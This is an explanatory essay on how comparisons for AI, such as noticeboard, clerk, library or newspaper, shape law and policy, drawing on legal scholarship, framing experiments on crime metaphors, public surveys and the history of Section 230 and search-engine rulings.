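# How metaphors for AI shape its regulation

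## What a metaphor does in a regulatory decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as recognising a face, ranking job applicants or holding a conversation. The European Union adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, and many American states have passed AI laws too. The people who draft these laws, apply them in court or lobby over them usually compare AI with something they already know, such as a search engine, a student, a medicine or a nuclear weapon. The comparison helps them decide which existing laws cover AI and whether they need a new one. Scholars of law and technology have traced the same habit back through the internet and the motor car to the telegraph.

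A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as when someone calls an AI system a black box. An analogy argues that because two things are alike in some respect, what holds for one should hold for the other. The difference matters little in debates about AI rules, and Matthijs Maas uses the words more or less interchangeably in *AI is Like…* (2023), the Institute for Law & AI's survey of comparisons for AI. Either word can refer to a description of AI that suggests how to treat it by comparing it to something familiar, called the comparator. Comparators usually have laws of their own, called the attached rules, and much of a comparison's legal force comes from them. For example, a judge may think of an email as a letter or as a postcard, and Ryan Calo points out in *Robots as Legal Metaphors* that this choice determines how much constitutional protection against government searches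 the judge will give it.

Much of the current argument concerns large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the text that comes next, which lets them produce text. A chatbot is a program that people converse with, and most recent chatbots are built on a large language model. An AI agent also takes actions, such as browsing the web or buying a ticket, to complete a task for someone.

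### From resemblance to rule

A comparison captures only some features of a technology, so whoever makes one begins by choosing which features to compare. In 1916, a federal court in Montana had to decide whether a statute ordering the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas also applied to a car. A car differs from a wagon, but the difference may not matter to a judge who focuses on the statute's purpose of keeping liquor out. The court held that the statute did not cover cars. Crootof and Ard (2021) use this case in *Structuring Techlaw*. They call the traits that count in such a decision "legally salient" and argue that they depend on the rule in question, so four wheels matter to a law on axles but not to a speed limit.

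Emphasizing one feature of an issue also gives priority to the values associated with it. Emphasizing the liquor puts public order first, while emphasizing the word "wagon" puts first the owner's right to know in advance what the law forbids. Presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out and others recede is called framing.

A metaphor for AI brings with it the rules that apply to the familiar thing. Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, breaks legal analogy into five steps. A known case has certain characteristics. The new case shares some of them. The law treats the known case in a certain way. Some principle explains that treatment. Because the new case falls under the same principle, it should be treated the same way. Sunstein calls finding the principle the crucial and most difficult step, and a slogan lets people skip it. Someone who declares that AI is the new electricity,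 for example, asserts a resemblance without explaining why electricity is regulated as it is.

Finally, the decision-maker judges whether existing law covers the case, covers it with some stretching, or leaves a legal gap, where no existing law applies. Guns that people print at home fall into a fairly clear gap in American federal law, because lawmakers regulated the sale and transfer of firearms and had little reason to regulate making one for personal use. Often, though, whether there is a gap depends on how someone phrases the question. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in which somebody invents the houseboat in a world that has one set of laws for houses and another for boats. Someone who asks whether it is more like a house or a boat will choose between existing laws, while someone who asks whether anything in the law resembles a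 floating home will set out to write a new one. Crootof and Ard think that most existing law fits most new technologies most of the time, and they call the complaint that law cannot keep up with technology facile. That complaint is also a metaphor, of a race that the law is losing, and *Recurring Dilemmas*, an article on law and technological change, finds it in debates about railways, in vitro fertilisation and computers.

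### A city chatbot seen three ways

Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits. A resident asks whether she can claim housing support while a lodger rents her spare room. The chatbot wrongly answers no, and she loses four months of payments before a neighbour tells her she can claim.

One official thinks of the chatbot as a noticeboard that displays the city's information at any hour, in several languages, without a queue. The metaphor makes access to information the most prominent value and brings in the rules for public notices, which must be kept up to date and legible to people with disabilities. A notice does not change the law of benefits, so a reader who relied on a wrong one has no claim against the city. On this view existing law is enough, and the remedy is to correct the notice. American tax practice comes close to this view. On Notice & Comment,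 the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky explain that a taxpayer who follows a federal agency's automated advice into an error may owe both the unpaid tax and a penalty for the position she took on that advice.

The resident's own account suggests a different comparison, because she described her household and got an answer about her case, as she would from a clerk at a counter. This comparison emphasizes fair treatment and the rules that bind officials, who must treat like cases alike, give reasons, keep a record and tell people how to appeal. These rules assume an employee whom the city can question and retrain, and a written refusal that starts the time limit for an appeal. The chat provided neither. Anyone who accepts the clerk comparison is therefore likely to find a gap, above all on whether the city must stand by what its chatbot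 told her. That question is also unsettled at the federal level. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted 20 recommendations based on Blank and Osofsky's work. According to the two scholars' *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, in The Regulatory Review, the recommendations encourage agencies to let users obtain a written record of the exchange and ask agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance should excuse a user from penalties. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* reports that the Conference did not adopt a stronger proposal, which would have bound agencies to their automated guidance at least far enough to protect people who reasonably relied on it.

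A procurement officer might compare the chatbot to a vending machine that dropped the wrong item after the resident made her selection. On this view, reliable service matters most, and the relevant rules are the testing, repair and refund terms of the purchase contract with the supplier. These rules would have to be adapted somewhat, since a refund on a free answer is worth nothing and it is unclear whether an answer is a good or a service. Crootof and Ard describe the same problem with "smart" speakers. An American buyer whose ordinary speaker stopped working could rely on a warranty that the law implies in sales of goods, but it is uncertain whether that warranty applies when a company remotely switches off a speaker's "smart" functions. The procurement officer will probably want an amended definition or a better contract rather than a new statute.

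The software and the error are the same in all three accounts. But the comparison does not determine the answer. A campaigner for new law could accept the comparison to a noticeboard and still object that the software, unlike a noticeboard, asked the reader about her lodger.

New York City ran a real chatbot of this sort for businesses. It told users that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law forbids except in rare circumstances. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the mayor's chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, likened it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes at first and later improved. That comparison encourages patience with a young technology. It implies hardly any rules, and it leaves the people who act on the errors to bear the consequences in the meantime. Building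 the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By January 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down.

### Why judges and legislators both do it

The plainest reason for extending existing law is that judges must decide the case in front of them, usually without power to write a new scheme. Extending a rule also takes less work than making one, familiar categories come to mind first, and people are more comfortable with the legal framework they know. Sunstein's explanation is that judges who would never agree on the ultimate purpose of a law can still agree that one case resembles another. Similarly, amending a treaty is slow, so governments have preferred to treat cyberwar as a version of conduct that existing treaties already regulate.

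A single case can invite several comparisons, each accurate in some respect. In *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a company that rented subscribers tiny antennas for recording broadcast television and watching it online. The company compared its service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which earlier cases had allowed. The majority compared it to cable television, and the company lost. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers library cards, a comparison that would have put the responsibility on the customers.

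Legislators use comparisons even though they are free to write new law. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 state committees on AI in the United States, and finds that the committees struggled to define their subject and turned to earlier technologies instead. Illinois compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts compared it to the space race. Comparisons also hold the attention of busy lawmakers with little technical training, and a lawmaker who wonders whether a licensing scheme or a safety agency would work for AI has to look at where one has worked before. Migineishvili and colleagues infer that a legislature that thinks of the internet would attend to open standards and consumer rights, while one that thinks of a space race would fund research and worry about national security. The study documents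 the comparisons but does not show that any of them produced a bill.

### Who fights over the comparison

If a comparison determines which rules apply, people affected by those rules have a reason to promote the comparison that suits them. Ride-hailing firms have called themselves data companies because they would otherwise face taxi regulation. Social media platforms have insisted that they are technology companies, not media companies. Labour advocates compare gig workers to employees, the industry compares them to independent contractors, and others say gig workers fit neither category and need their own law. Campaigners against autonomous weapons speak of "killer robots". Small differences in wording also matter. Crootof and Ard observe that after an accident the phrase "driverless car" suggests that the responsible person is missing, whereas "self-driving car" suggests that the vehicle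 acted by itself, which can draw attention away from the firm that designed or sold it.

Professions compete over metaphors for similar reasons, since the choice can affect their liability and standing. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a review of recent research, describes a 2025 radiology paper in which Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that responsibility can shift from the radiologist to the machine if doctors call an AI system an assistant or an ally, while the word "tool" keeps it with the radiologist. Engineers also have an interest, because lawmakers learn about the technology from them. In *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) urged roboticists to choose their metaphors carefully when talking to lawmakers.

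Who gets consulted matters a good deal. New Jersey's committee said the state should prioritise underserved communities, but of the 35 outside participants who informed its work, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

### Five stages and 55 comparisons

These contests begin well before a bill or a lawsuit. Maas distinguishes five stages at which comparisons have an effect, starting with innovation. By one account, engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" kept believing in it after General Motors cancelled its early model, the EV1. At the second stage, comparisons influence who studies a technology's impacts. When scholars likened software code to legal text, more lawyers began to examine how code affects people. At the third stage, the regulatory agenda, vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines,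 though the same approach has done less against killer robots.

The next stage is policymaking. Officials who call AI systems products will look to product safety law, and may then overlook risks that arise during development or harms to fundamental rights. The influence of metaphors has limits, though. In a 2011 experiment, calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" affected which remedies people preferred, but law-and-order remedies were the most common choice under both metaphors. The last stage is legislation and the courts, where even a plain statutory term can mislead. Judges in many countries read words in their ordinary meaning, so "frontier AI" may mean something in court that the experts who coined it did not intend. Most of Maas's examples come from other technologies and were reconstructed by scholars after the fact, so they make the influence of metaphors plausible but don't measure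 it.

Maas also collected 55 comparisons for AI and sorted them into five groups, according to what each is about.

| Group | One entry | What it brings forward |
|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | Organism | How a system's behaviour develops and what it is for |
| Operation: how AI works | Hidden human labour | The workers behind seemingly automatic systems, and hype that distracts from them |
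| Relation: how people stand towards AI | Mirror to humanity | Bias as a reflection of society's own |
| Function: what people use AI for | Judge | Due process, the rule of law, bias |
| Impact: AI's side effects | Environmental pollutant | Energy use and the costs of the supply chain |

The invented city chatbot would fit several rows. If it gave worse advice to immigrants, comparing it to a mirror would suggest that the fault lies in the society that produced its training text, while comparing it to a judge would suggest that the city had denied those residents a fair hearing. Maas offers the list as a non-exhaustive survey of what comparisons can emphasise. There is less evidence about what they emphasise in practice, and according to Making Science Public, there seems to be no systematic study yet that combines research on public values with research on AI metaphors.

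Claire Boine (2026) argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that narratives, which for her include both public metaphors and experts' mental models, determine what a regulatory framework covers. She therefore calls choosing a narrative "in itself a form of governance", one that affects people before any rule exists. Her main legal example is the EU's AI Act. Its first drafters had in mind software that scores and sorts people, because the scandals of the preceding years concerned biased hiring tools and wrongful accusations of benefit fraud. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, lawmakers added provisions based on a different picture, in which general-purpose systems grow more dangerous as developers put more computing power into them. A harmful system that fits neither picture can escape the strictest duties in both sets of provisions.

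Boine's argument is strongest on scope, because anyone can check what the Act leaves out. It is weaker on causes, because two case studies cannot show what lawmakers would have written with another story in mind, and the scandals and ChatGPT were real events that could have influenced them directly. Boine argues that lawmakers will always rely on some story when nobody can settle what AI is, but that they can at least choose it knowingly.

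## Experiments on whether metaphors change policy preferences

Psychologists can test a metaphor's influence more directly than Maas and Boine could, by randomly assigning people to read texts that differ only in the metaphor and then asking them what should be done. The best-known such experiments are about crime.

### Crime as a beast and as a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students at two Californian universities to read a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. The rest of the report, mostly crime figures, was the same for everyone. The students then wrote what Addison should do about crime. Two coders sorted the answers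 into enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, and social reform, such as better schools or a stronger economy.

Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement and 26% proposed reform. Of those who read about a virus, 56% proposed enforcement and 44% proposed reform. The metaphor made a difference of 18 points, but a majority chose enforcement under both versions. When asked to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 students picked the metaphor, and most chose the statistics.

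Thibodeau and Boroditsky then repeated the test with American adults recruited online. Changing a single word in the first sentence, from "beast" to "virus", produced a similar gap, with 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group proposing enforcement. Many of these people had simply asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more officers visiting schools. When the researchers reclassified the ambiguous replies using participants' answers about a police officer's role, enforcement fell to 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group. So whether most people in both groups wanted enforcement depends partly on how one reads a request for more police.

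The metaphor had no effect in two of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's variations. In one, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. In the other, the metaphor came in the report's last sentence. They infer that readers use an early metaphor to interpret what follows, so that a phrase like "defense systems have weakened" means something different in a story about a beast than in a story about a virus.

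### The dispute over neighbourhood watches

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), a second set of crime experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the same effect when people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers thought that this design left room for other explanations, and ran a follow-up, *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version that began "Crime is a problem", to see what people preferred without either metaphor, and versions without the later phrases that could support both metaphors. In two of their four experiments, one Dutch and one American, they asked for people's preferences both before and after they read the text.

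The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments, including the last, which had 1,026 participants so that it could pick up a small effect. Reading about crime did make a difference. In the American before-and-after experiment, the average number of enforcement measures among a person's top two choices rose from 0.75 to 1.15, and the rise was about the same whether the text mentioned a beast, a virus or a problem.

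Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), tracing the disagreement to one of the five measures, neighbourhood watches and community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. In 2014, however, 242 people rated the measures from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), and this measure averaged 37, down from 59 in an earlier survey. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled 350 of the other team's participants with 526 new ones and analysed the results twice, counting the measure first as enforcement and then as reform. The table gives the share of people who chose enforcement in the main experiments; some of the percentages were calculated from the published counts.

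| Experiment | People counted | Read "beast" | Read "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, students | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| The same, 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, first choice | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, pooled, watches as enforcement | 876 | 54% | 61% |
| The same, watches as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% |
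| The same authors, 2015, patrols or school reform only | 521 | 61% | 53% |

If neighborhood watches count as enforcement, people who read the virus metaphor appear to favor enforcement more than those who read the beast metaphor, the reverse of the 2011 result. If watches count as reform, the 2011 pattern returns but is much weaker. Counting them as reform is defensible, since people in 2014 also matched watches to the virus metaphor more often than to the beast. But the researchers chose this classification after seeing the data, and the earlier rating of 59 came from only 35 people. Their experiment with two options avoids the problem, because patrols are clearly enforcement and school reform clearly is not. It found a gap of about eight points, which was barely statistically significant.

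Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2011 that people's answers differed more by metaphor than by political party. By 2015 the difference by party was larger. In the two-option experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as wide as the one between people who read the beast metaphor and people who read the virus metaphor.

The two teams also disagree about the plain version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky object that "problem" is not neutral, because people rate it as describing less severe crime than "beast" or "virus" does. The objection is fair, and it also applies to AI. "Software" and "automated system" have associations of their own, so neither is a neutral term against which to test "assistant" or "black box".

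### The average across political topics

The results on crime were unstable and cover only one topic. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments on political messages, with 34,783 participants in all. It included only experiments that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, which excludes the 2011 crime study.

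They found a small average effect, 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor suggested. If 100 people who had read the plain message lined up by opinion, the average reader of the metaphor would stand at about the 54th place. The estimate may be somewhat high, because studies in journals showed larger effects (0.13) than dissertations and other less prominent work (0.05), although that difference could be due to chance.

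The average combines two kinds of experiment with different results. In 55 of them, researchers varied metaphorical words, and the effect was only 0.04. In the other 36, a comparison organised the whole message, as when a news story treats an election as a military campaign and dwells on each side's tactics, and the effect was 0.22. The larger figure isn't a clean measure of metaphor, because such stories need not contain any metaphorical words and may differ from the plain version in content as well as wording. Still, if the pattern holds for AI, a metaphorical word in a headline should have less effect than testimony that develops a comparison in detail, for instance by explaining how a drug gets approved and then proposing the same steps for AI models.

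The metaphors also changed beliefs, such as who is to blame, more than attitudes, such as support for a policy (effects of 0.29 and 0.10). Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people intended to do, and none of the 91 experiments measured political behaviour.

However, experimenters may be testing fairly mild metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, compares these experiments with the work of discourse analysts, who study the language of real politics and typically examine more negative and extreme metaphors. "Killer robots" is that kind of metaphor, so the average effect of milder ones may understate its effect.

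### What people compare AI with

Researchers on AI have mostly studied which metaphors people use and how much they trust the technology. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each month's sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers asked each person for the best metaphor for how AI works, starting with "AI is like", and a reason for choosing it. They blocked copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too similar to ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped similar answers, and the team merged the groups by hand into 20.

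People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Only 57 people (0.5%) called AI a thief, although many lawsuits accuse AI firms of taking other people's work.

The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34% over the period. More people compared AI with a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer with a computer, a search engine or a mirror. Cheng and colleagues also used software to score how warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Warmth scores rose by 41%, while competence scores fell by 8%.

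They then checked whether the metaphors helped to predict trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust between people. Adding the metaphors, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness derived from them, raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI in future, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. These are correlations, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already like it.

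Two experiments from before ChatGPT give better causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the wording. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) showed 397 people one of ten labels for a system that makes or supports decisions, among them "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". They then gave 622 people a story in which a system or a human manager assigned maintenance work or judged a call-centre employee, and varied the name of the system. The label changed how complex people thought such a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

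Langer and colleagues point out that official documents vary their terms just as much. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI referred to algorithms, AI systems and robots, whereas the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, uses the term "automated means". If the label alone changes what people expect of a system, consultations on "AI" and on "automated means" could draw different answers about the same software.

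Neither team asked people which rules they wanted, and trust is a poor measure of that. A parent who thinks of a chatbot as a friendly teacher might trust it with homework and for that reason want strict rules on what it may tell a child.

A better test would assign the descriptions at random and measure opinions before and after. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answer a survey about AI, read a packet that describes an AI system in either human-like or plain language, and then answer the survey again. Another group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check whether one reading session can change opinions. If those articles changed no one's opinions, finding no effect from human-like wording would show only that one session is too weak to do so.

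### From survey respondents to judges and legislators

The online crime experiments took five or six minutes, and the answers had no consequences. Judges and legislators have staff, a record to read and a decision to defend. Many also have firm views already, which may make metaphors less likely to sway them. In 2011, Republicans' answers matched the metaphor they had read only 49% of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject. Most people feel they understand crime, while fewer feel that way about large language models, so a legislator without technical training may rely on a metaphor more than readers of the Addison report did.

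Officials also hear rival metaphors, whereas most of the crime experiments gave each person only one. The exception is the first experiment in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which people saw both and could work out that the virus metaphor went with reform and the beast metaphor with enforcement. A court hearing is more like that experiment, since each side has a lawyer whose job is to attack the other's comparison. But being aware of a comparison doesn't make it harmless. The justices in *Aereo* heard the rival comparisons and still disagreed over which to use.

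When an experiment repeated a message or measured people's opinions more than once, Brugman and colleagues used only the first exposure or measurement. Their average therefore cannot show whether the effect fades within a week or grows as a committee hears the same comparison for months. Thibodeau and Boroditsky expect repeated and elaborated metaphors to produce larger shifts, which is plausible, but their experiments did not test this.

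The biggest difference is that the beast and virus metaphors did not determine which law applied. A participant who accepted the beast metaphor could still recommend better schools, but a judge who accepts that an online service is like cable television has to apply the rules for cable television, even if she would prefer a different policy. A comparison can therefore decide a case without changing anyone's opinion about what the law ought to be, and an opinion survey would not detect that effect.

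## Library or newspaper: how comparisons shaped internet law

In the early 1990s many Americans went online through companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy, which sold subscribers access to news, shopping and message boards. Users sometimes posted libels (false written statements that damage someone's reputation), and the people they wrote about sued the companies. No statute covered these cases, so judges had to choose between two rules developed for print. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is as liable for a libel it prints as the person who wrote it. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel.

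### CompuServe's library and Prodigy's newspaper

CompuServe hired an outside firm to run its Journalism Forum, which carried a newsletter called Rumorville. A rival newsletter sued CompuServe over Rumorville's statements about it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York described CompuServe's service as "in essence an electronic, for-profit library" and applied the distributor rule. CompuServe had no chance to read Rumorville before it appeared and, like a newsstand, could not check everything it carried. It won because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements. *The CompuServe Case* (1992), a commentary from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains that the law spares booksellers because having to review every book for libel would discourage them from selling books at all. The library comparison therefore gives priority to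 the public's access to information. According to the commentary, the ruling would probably protect most services on which users post freely, but not Prodigy.

Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. Its software screened posts for offensive language, and contractors called board leaders could delete messages that broke its guidelines. When an unidentified user wrote on its Money Talk board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed "major criminal fraud" in a share offering, the firm sued Prodigy. Prodigy argued that it was like a bookshop, and that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. But it had compared itself to a newspaper in 1990, when its marketing copy defended its standards with the line "Certainly no responsible newspaper does less," according to Editor & Publisher's *Prodigy To Appeal State Court Decision*.

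In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the trial judge, Ain (1995), ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. Ain agreed with the CompuServe decision and thought that message boards in general should be classed with bookstores and libraries, but held that Prodigy had lost that status by its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". On this view, a company that attracts customers by promising control should answer for what it lets through.

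The newspaper comparison was accurate about Prodigy's concern for good taste. The strict rule for newspapers, however, rests on the expectation that editors read what they print and can ask whether it is true. Software that looks for swear words learns nothing about a share offering, and Prodigy told Editor & Publisher that it had never taken responsibility for factual content. In Crootof and Ard's terms, the court treated the wrong trait as legally salient. (The accusation also turned out to have substance, since Jordan Belfort, the firm's founder, was later convicted of securities fraud.)

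Together, the two rulings punished moderation. A service that deleted nothing was treated like a library and faced little risk of liability, while one that deleted some offensive posts became liable for any libel it missed. The R Street Institute's *Section 230*, a think tank's account, calls this the "moderator's dilemma". Ain had anticipated the objection and replied that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover its extra risk. That might be true of a small board, but for a service with 60,000 messages a day, it would have been cheaper to stop moderating.

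### How Congress discarded both comparisons

Congress was already debating online pornography. Senator James Exon proposed making it a crime to post "indecent" material where minors could see it, and the Senate approved his amendment in June 1995 by 84 votes to 16. Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman who used both CompuServe and Prodigy, wrote a rival measure with the Democrat Ron Wyden. In *Section 230*, Cox (2022) blames the Senate's vote on a mistaken comparison with broadcasting. He argues that senators were used to regulating a few stations that addressed a passive audience, whereas on the internet every user was in effect a broadcaster and no agency could screen them all. Cox is not a neutral witness, but the House approved his measure by 420 votes to 4.

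The two sponsors, Cox and Wyden, used their own comparison, which treated the family home as the place to control content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) quotes Cox's wish to help parents control what arrives "at the front door of our house" and Wyden's argument that families could guard "the portals of cyberspace" better than bureaucrats. Negotiators put both measures into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency rules the following year, but the Cox–Wyden measure survived as Section 230.

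Section 230's main rule is that no provider or user of an online service shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Unusually, the rule forbids a comparison, so a court may no longer reason that Prodigy resembles a newspaper and therefore has a newspaper's legal duties. The negotiators wrote in their report that they meant to overrule the Prodigy decision. A second rule protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The heading above both rules calls this "Good Samaritan" protection, a term from laws that shield passers-by from lawsuits if the first aid they give goes wrong. Congress thus replaced the comparison to an editor with one to a helpful stranger, who deserves encouragement even when the help is incomplete.

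The protection covers only other people's content. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" is an "information content provider" and can be held liable for that information like any other speaker. A federal appeals court explained the test in 2008 in a case about Roommates.com, a website that required users to state their preferences about a roommate's sex, sexual orientation and children. Housing law prohibits some advertisements that state such preferences. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers because it wrote the questions and made users answer them, but that it was not responsible for what users typed into a blank comments box. The court said a website becomes a developer if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Lawyers now disagree about how to apply this test to chatbots. Quartz (2026) introduced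 that dispute by retelling the story of Prodigy and CompuServe.

Courts soon read the main rule broadly. Somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threats and complained to the company, which removed one advertisement, but a similar one appeared. He then argued that America Online was at least a distributor, and so was liable once it knew about the advertisements. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected this argument, reasoning that a distributor is a kind of publisher. After the ruling, comparing an online service to a library carried no more legal weight than comparing it to a newspaper.

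| What the service did | The 1991 and 1995 rulings together | Section 230 after *Zeran* |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed nothing and did not know of a user's libel | Not liable, like a library | Not liable |
| Reviewed nothing but learned of the libel and left it up | Could be liable, like a library that knows | Not liable |
| Deleted some offensive posts and missed the libel | Liable, like a newspaper | Not liable |
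| Wrote the libel itself | Liable | Liable |

The second row shows what people like Zeran lost under the statute, and much of the criticism concerns that loss. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas of the Supreme Court suggested that Section 230 might have left distributor liability in place. Critics have also gone back to comparing online services with older businesses. Thirty years after Section 230 passed, a text before the California State Assembly includes the complaint that the law gives technology companies a protection "not available to brick-and-mortar businesses".

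### Search results as opinions

Debates about chatbots often start by comparing them to a familiar technology, the search engine. Twenty years ago search engines were new, and courts explained them by comparing them to newspapers.

Search King, an Oklahoma company, ran a network that sold advertising on other people's websites. It priced the advertisements by PageRank, the score Google gave a page according to the links pointing to it. When its own score fell in 2002, Search King sued, alleging that Google had deliberately lowered the score to harm a competitor. A federal judge refused an injunction in January 2003 and dismissed the case in May. Reason's *Google News* (2003) quotes the central point, that there was "no conceivable way to prove" a page's relative significance false. The judge concluded that a ranking is an opinion protected by the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee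 in the US Constitution.

Search King's side had a good reply. *No Injunction for SearchKing*, a CITP Blog post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, reproduces a comment by someone who identified themselves as the company's lawyer. The commenter wrote that Google held a patent on PageRank and had presented it as objective, and asked how one can "invent" an opinion. The post answered that a fixed procedure can produce an opinion. That seems right, since a restaurant critic who awards stars by formula still chose the formula. But it leaves open whether the ranking was Google's honest opinion.

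The comparison to a newspaper became explicit in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (2014). Eight New York writers and video producers accused Baidu, China's most popular search engine, of blocking their pro-democracy work from its results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit, reasoning that it attacked "in essence editorial judgments" about which political ideas to promote. According to the Lincoln Daily News, Furman likened these judgments to those of a newspaper editor choosing stories. He limited the holding to the circumstances of the case but saw a "strong argument" for protecting search results from most regulation. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a paper that Google commissioned, had already made that argument.

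The newspaper comparison that had made Prodigy liable in 1995 protected Baidu in 2014. Newspapers are liable for libels they print, but they also have a right to choose what to print. *Stratton Oakmont* applied that liability to an online service, and *Zhang* applied the right to a search engine. Section 230 had meanwhile removed the liability for other people's pages, so a search company could claim an editor's freedom without being liable for those pages.

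In his 2014 article *Speech Engines*, the law professor James Grimmelmann weighed three ways of seeing a search engine, as a conduit, an editor or a trusted adviser. People who see a conduit, like a telephone line, think a search engine should carry every website's speech without favour. This view puts websites' chance to reach an audience first and supports a new law requiring neutral treatment. But neutrality is hard to define, because a search engine that ranked nothing would be useless. People who see an editor put the company's own freedom of speech first and see little room for regulation. Grimmelmann preferred to see an adviser. Users ask for help finding what they want, so they need an engine that is free to give its honest view and does not deceive them.

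If a search engine is compared to an adviser, a website could not complain merely because its ranking fell, but the state could act if a company presented results as the most relevant when it did not believe they were. Search King's allegation would then deserve a hearing on whether Google had downgraded the site to serve its users or to hurt a rival. Proof would be difficult because a court would have to find out what a company believed about millions of rankings.

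### Cyberspace as a place

Legislators and judges also needed a picture of the network as a whole. The Institute for Law & AI's survey quotes Rebecca Crootof comparing three popular names for it. "World Wide Web" suggests a structure that grew by itself and lies beyond regulation. "Information superhighway" emphasizes speed and commerce, and implies public funding and federal rules. "Cyberspace" can mean either a new frontier or one more territory with property and a government. The 1995 debate illustrates the first two. Exon prayed on the Senate floor about people "littering this information superhighway" with pornography, a metaphor that makes the pornography the government's responsibility, like litter on a public road. Cox thinks "World Wide Web" is apt because the network is global, so an American ban would only move the banned material abroad.

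A comparison with a physical auction house influenced how a court applied property law to a website. Bidder's Edge, a company that collected auction listings from many sites, sent automated programs to eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old claim against people who interfere with someone's movable property. Although the programs accounted for less than 2% of eBay's traffic, a federal judge in California granted an injunction in 2000, partly because imitators might overload the site. The judge also reasoned that an auction house with limited seating could keep out visitors, or robots, that had no intention of bidding. This comparison put the owner's control ahead of shoppers' interest in comparing prices.

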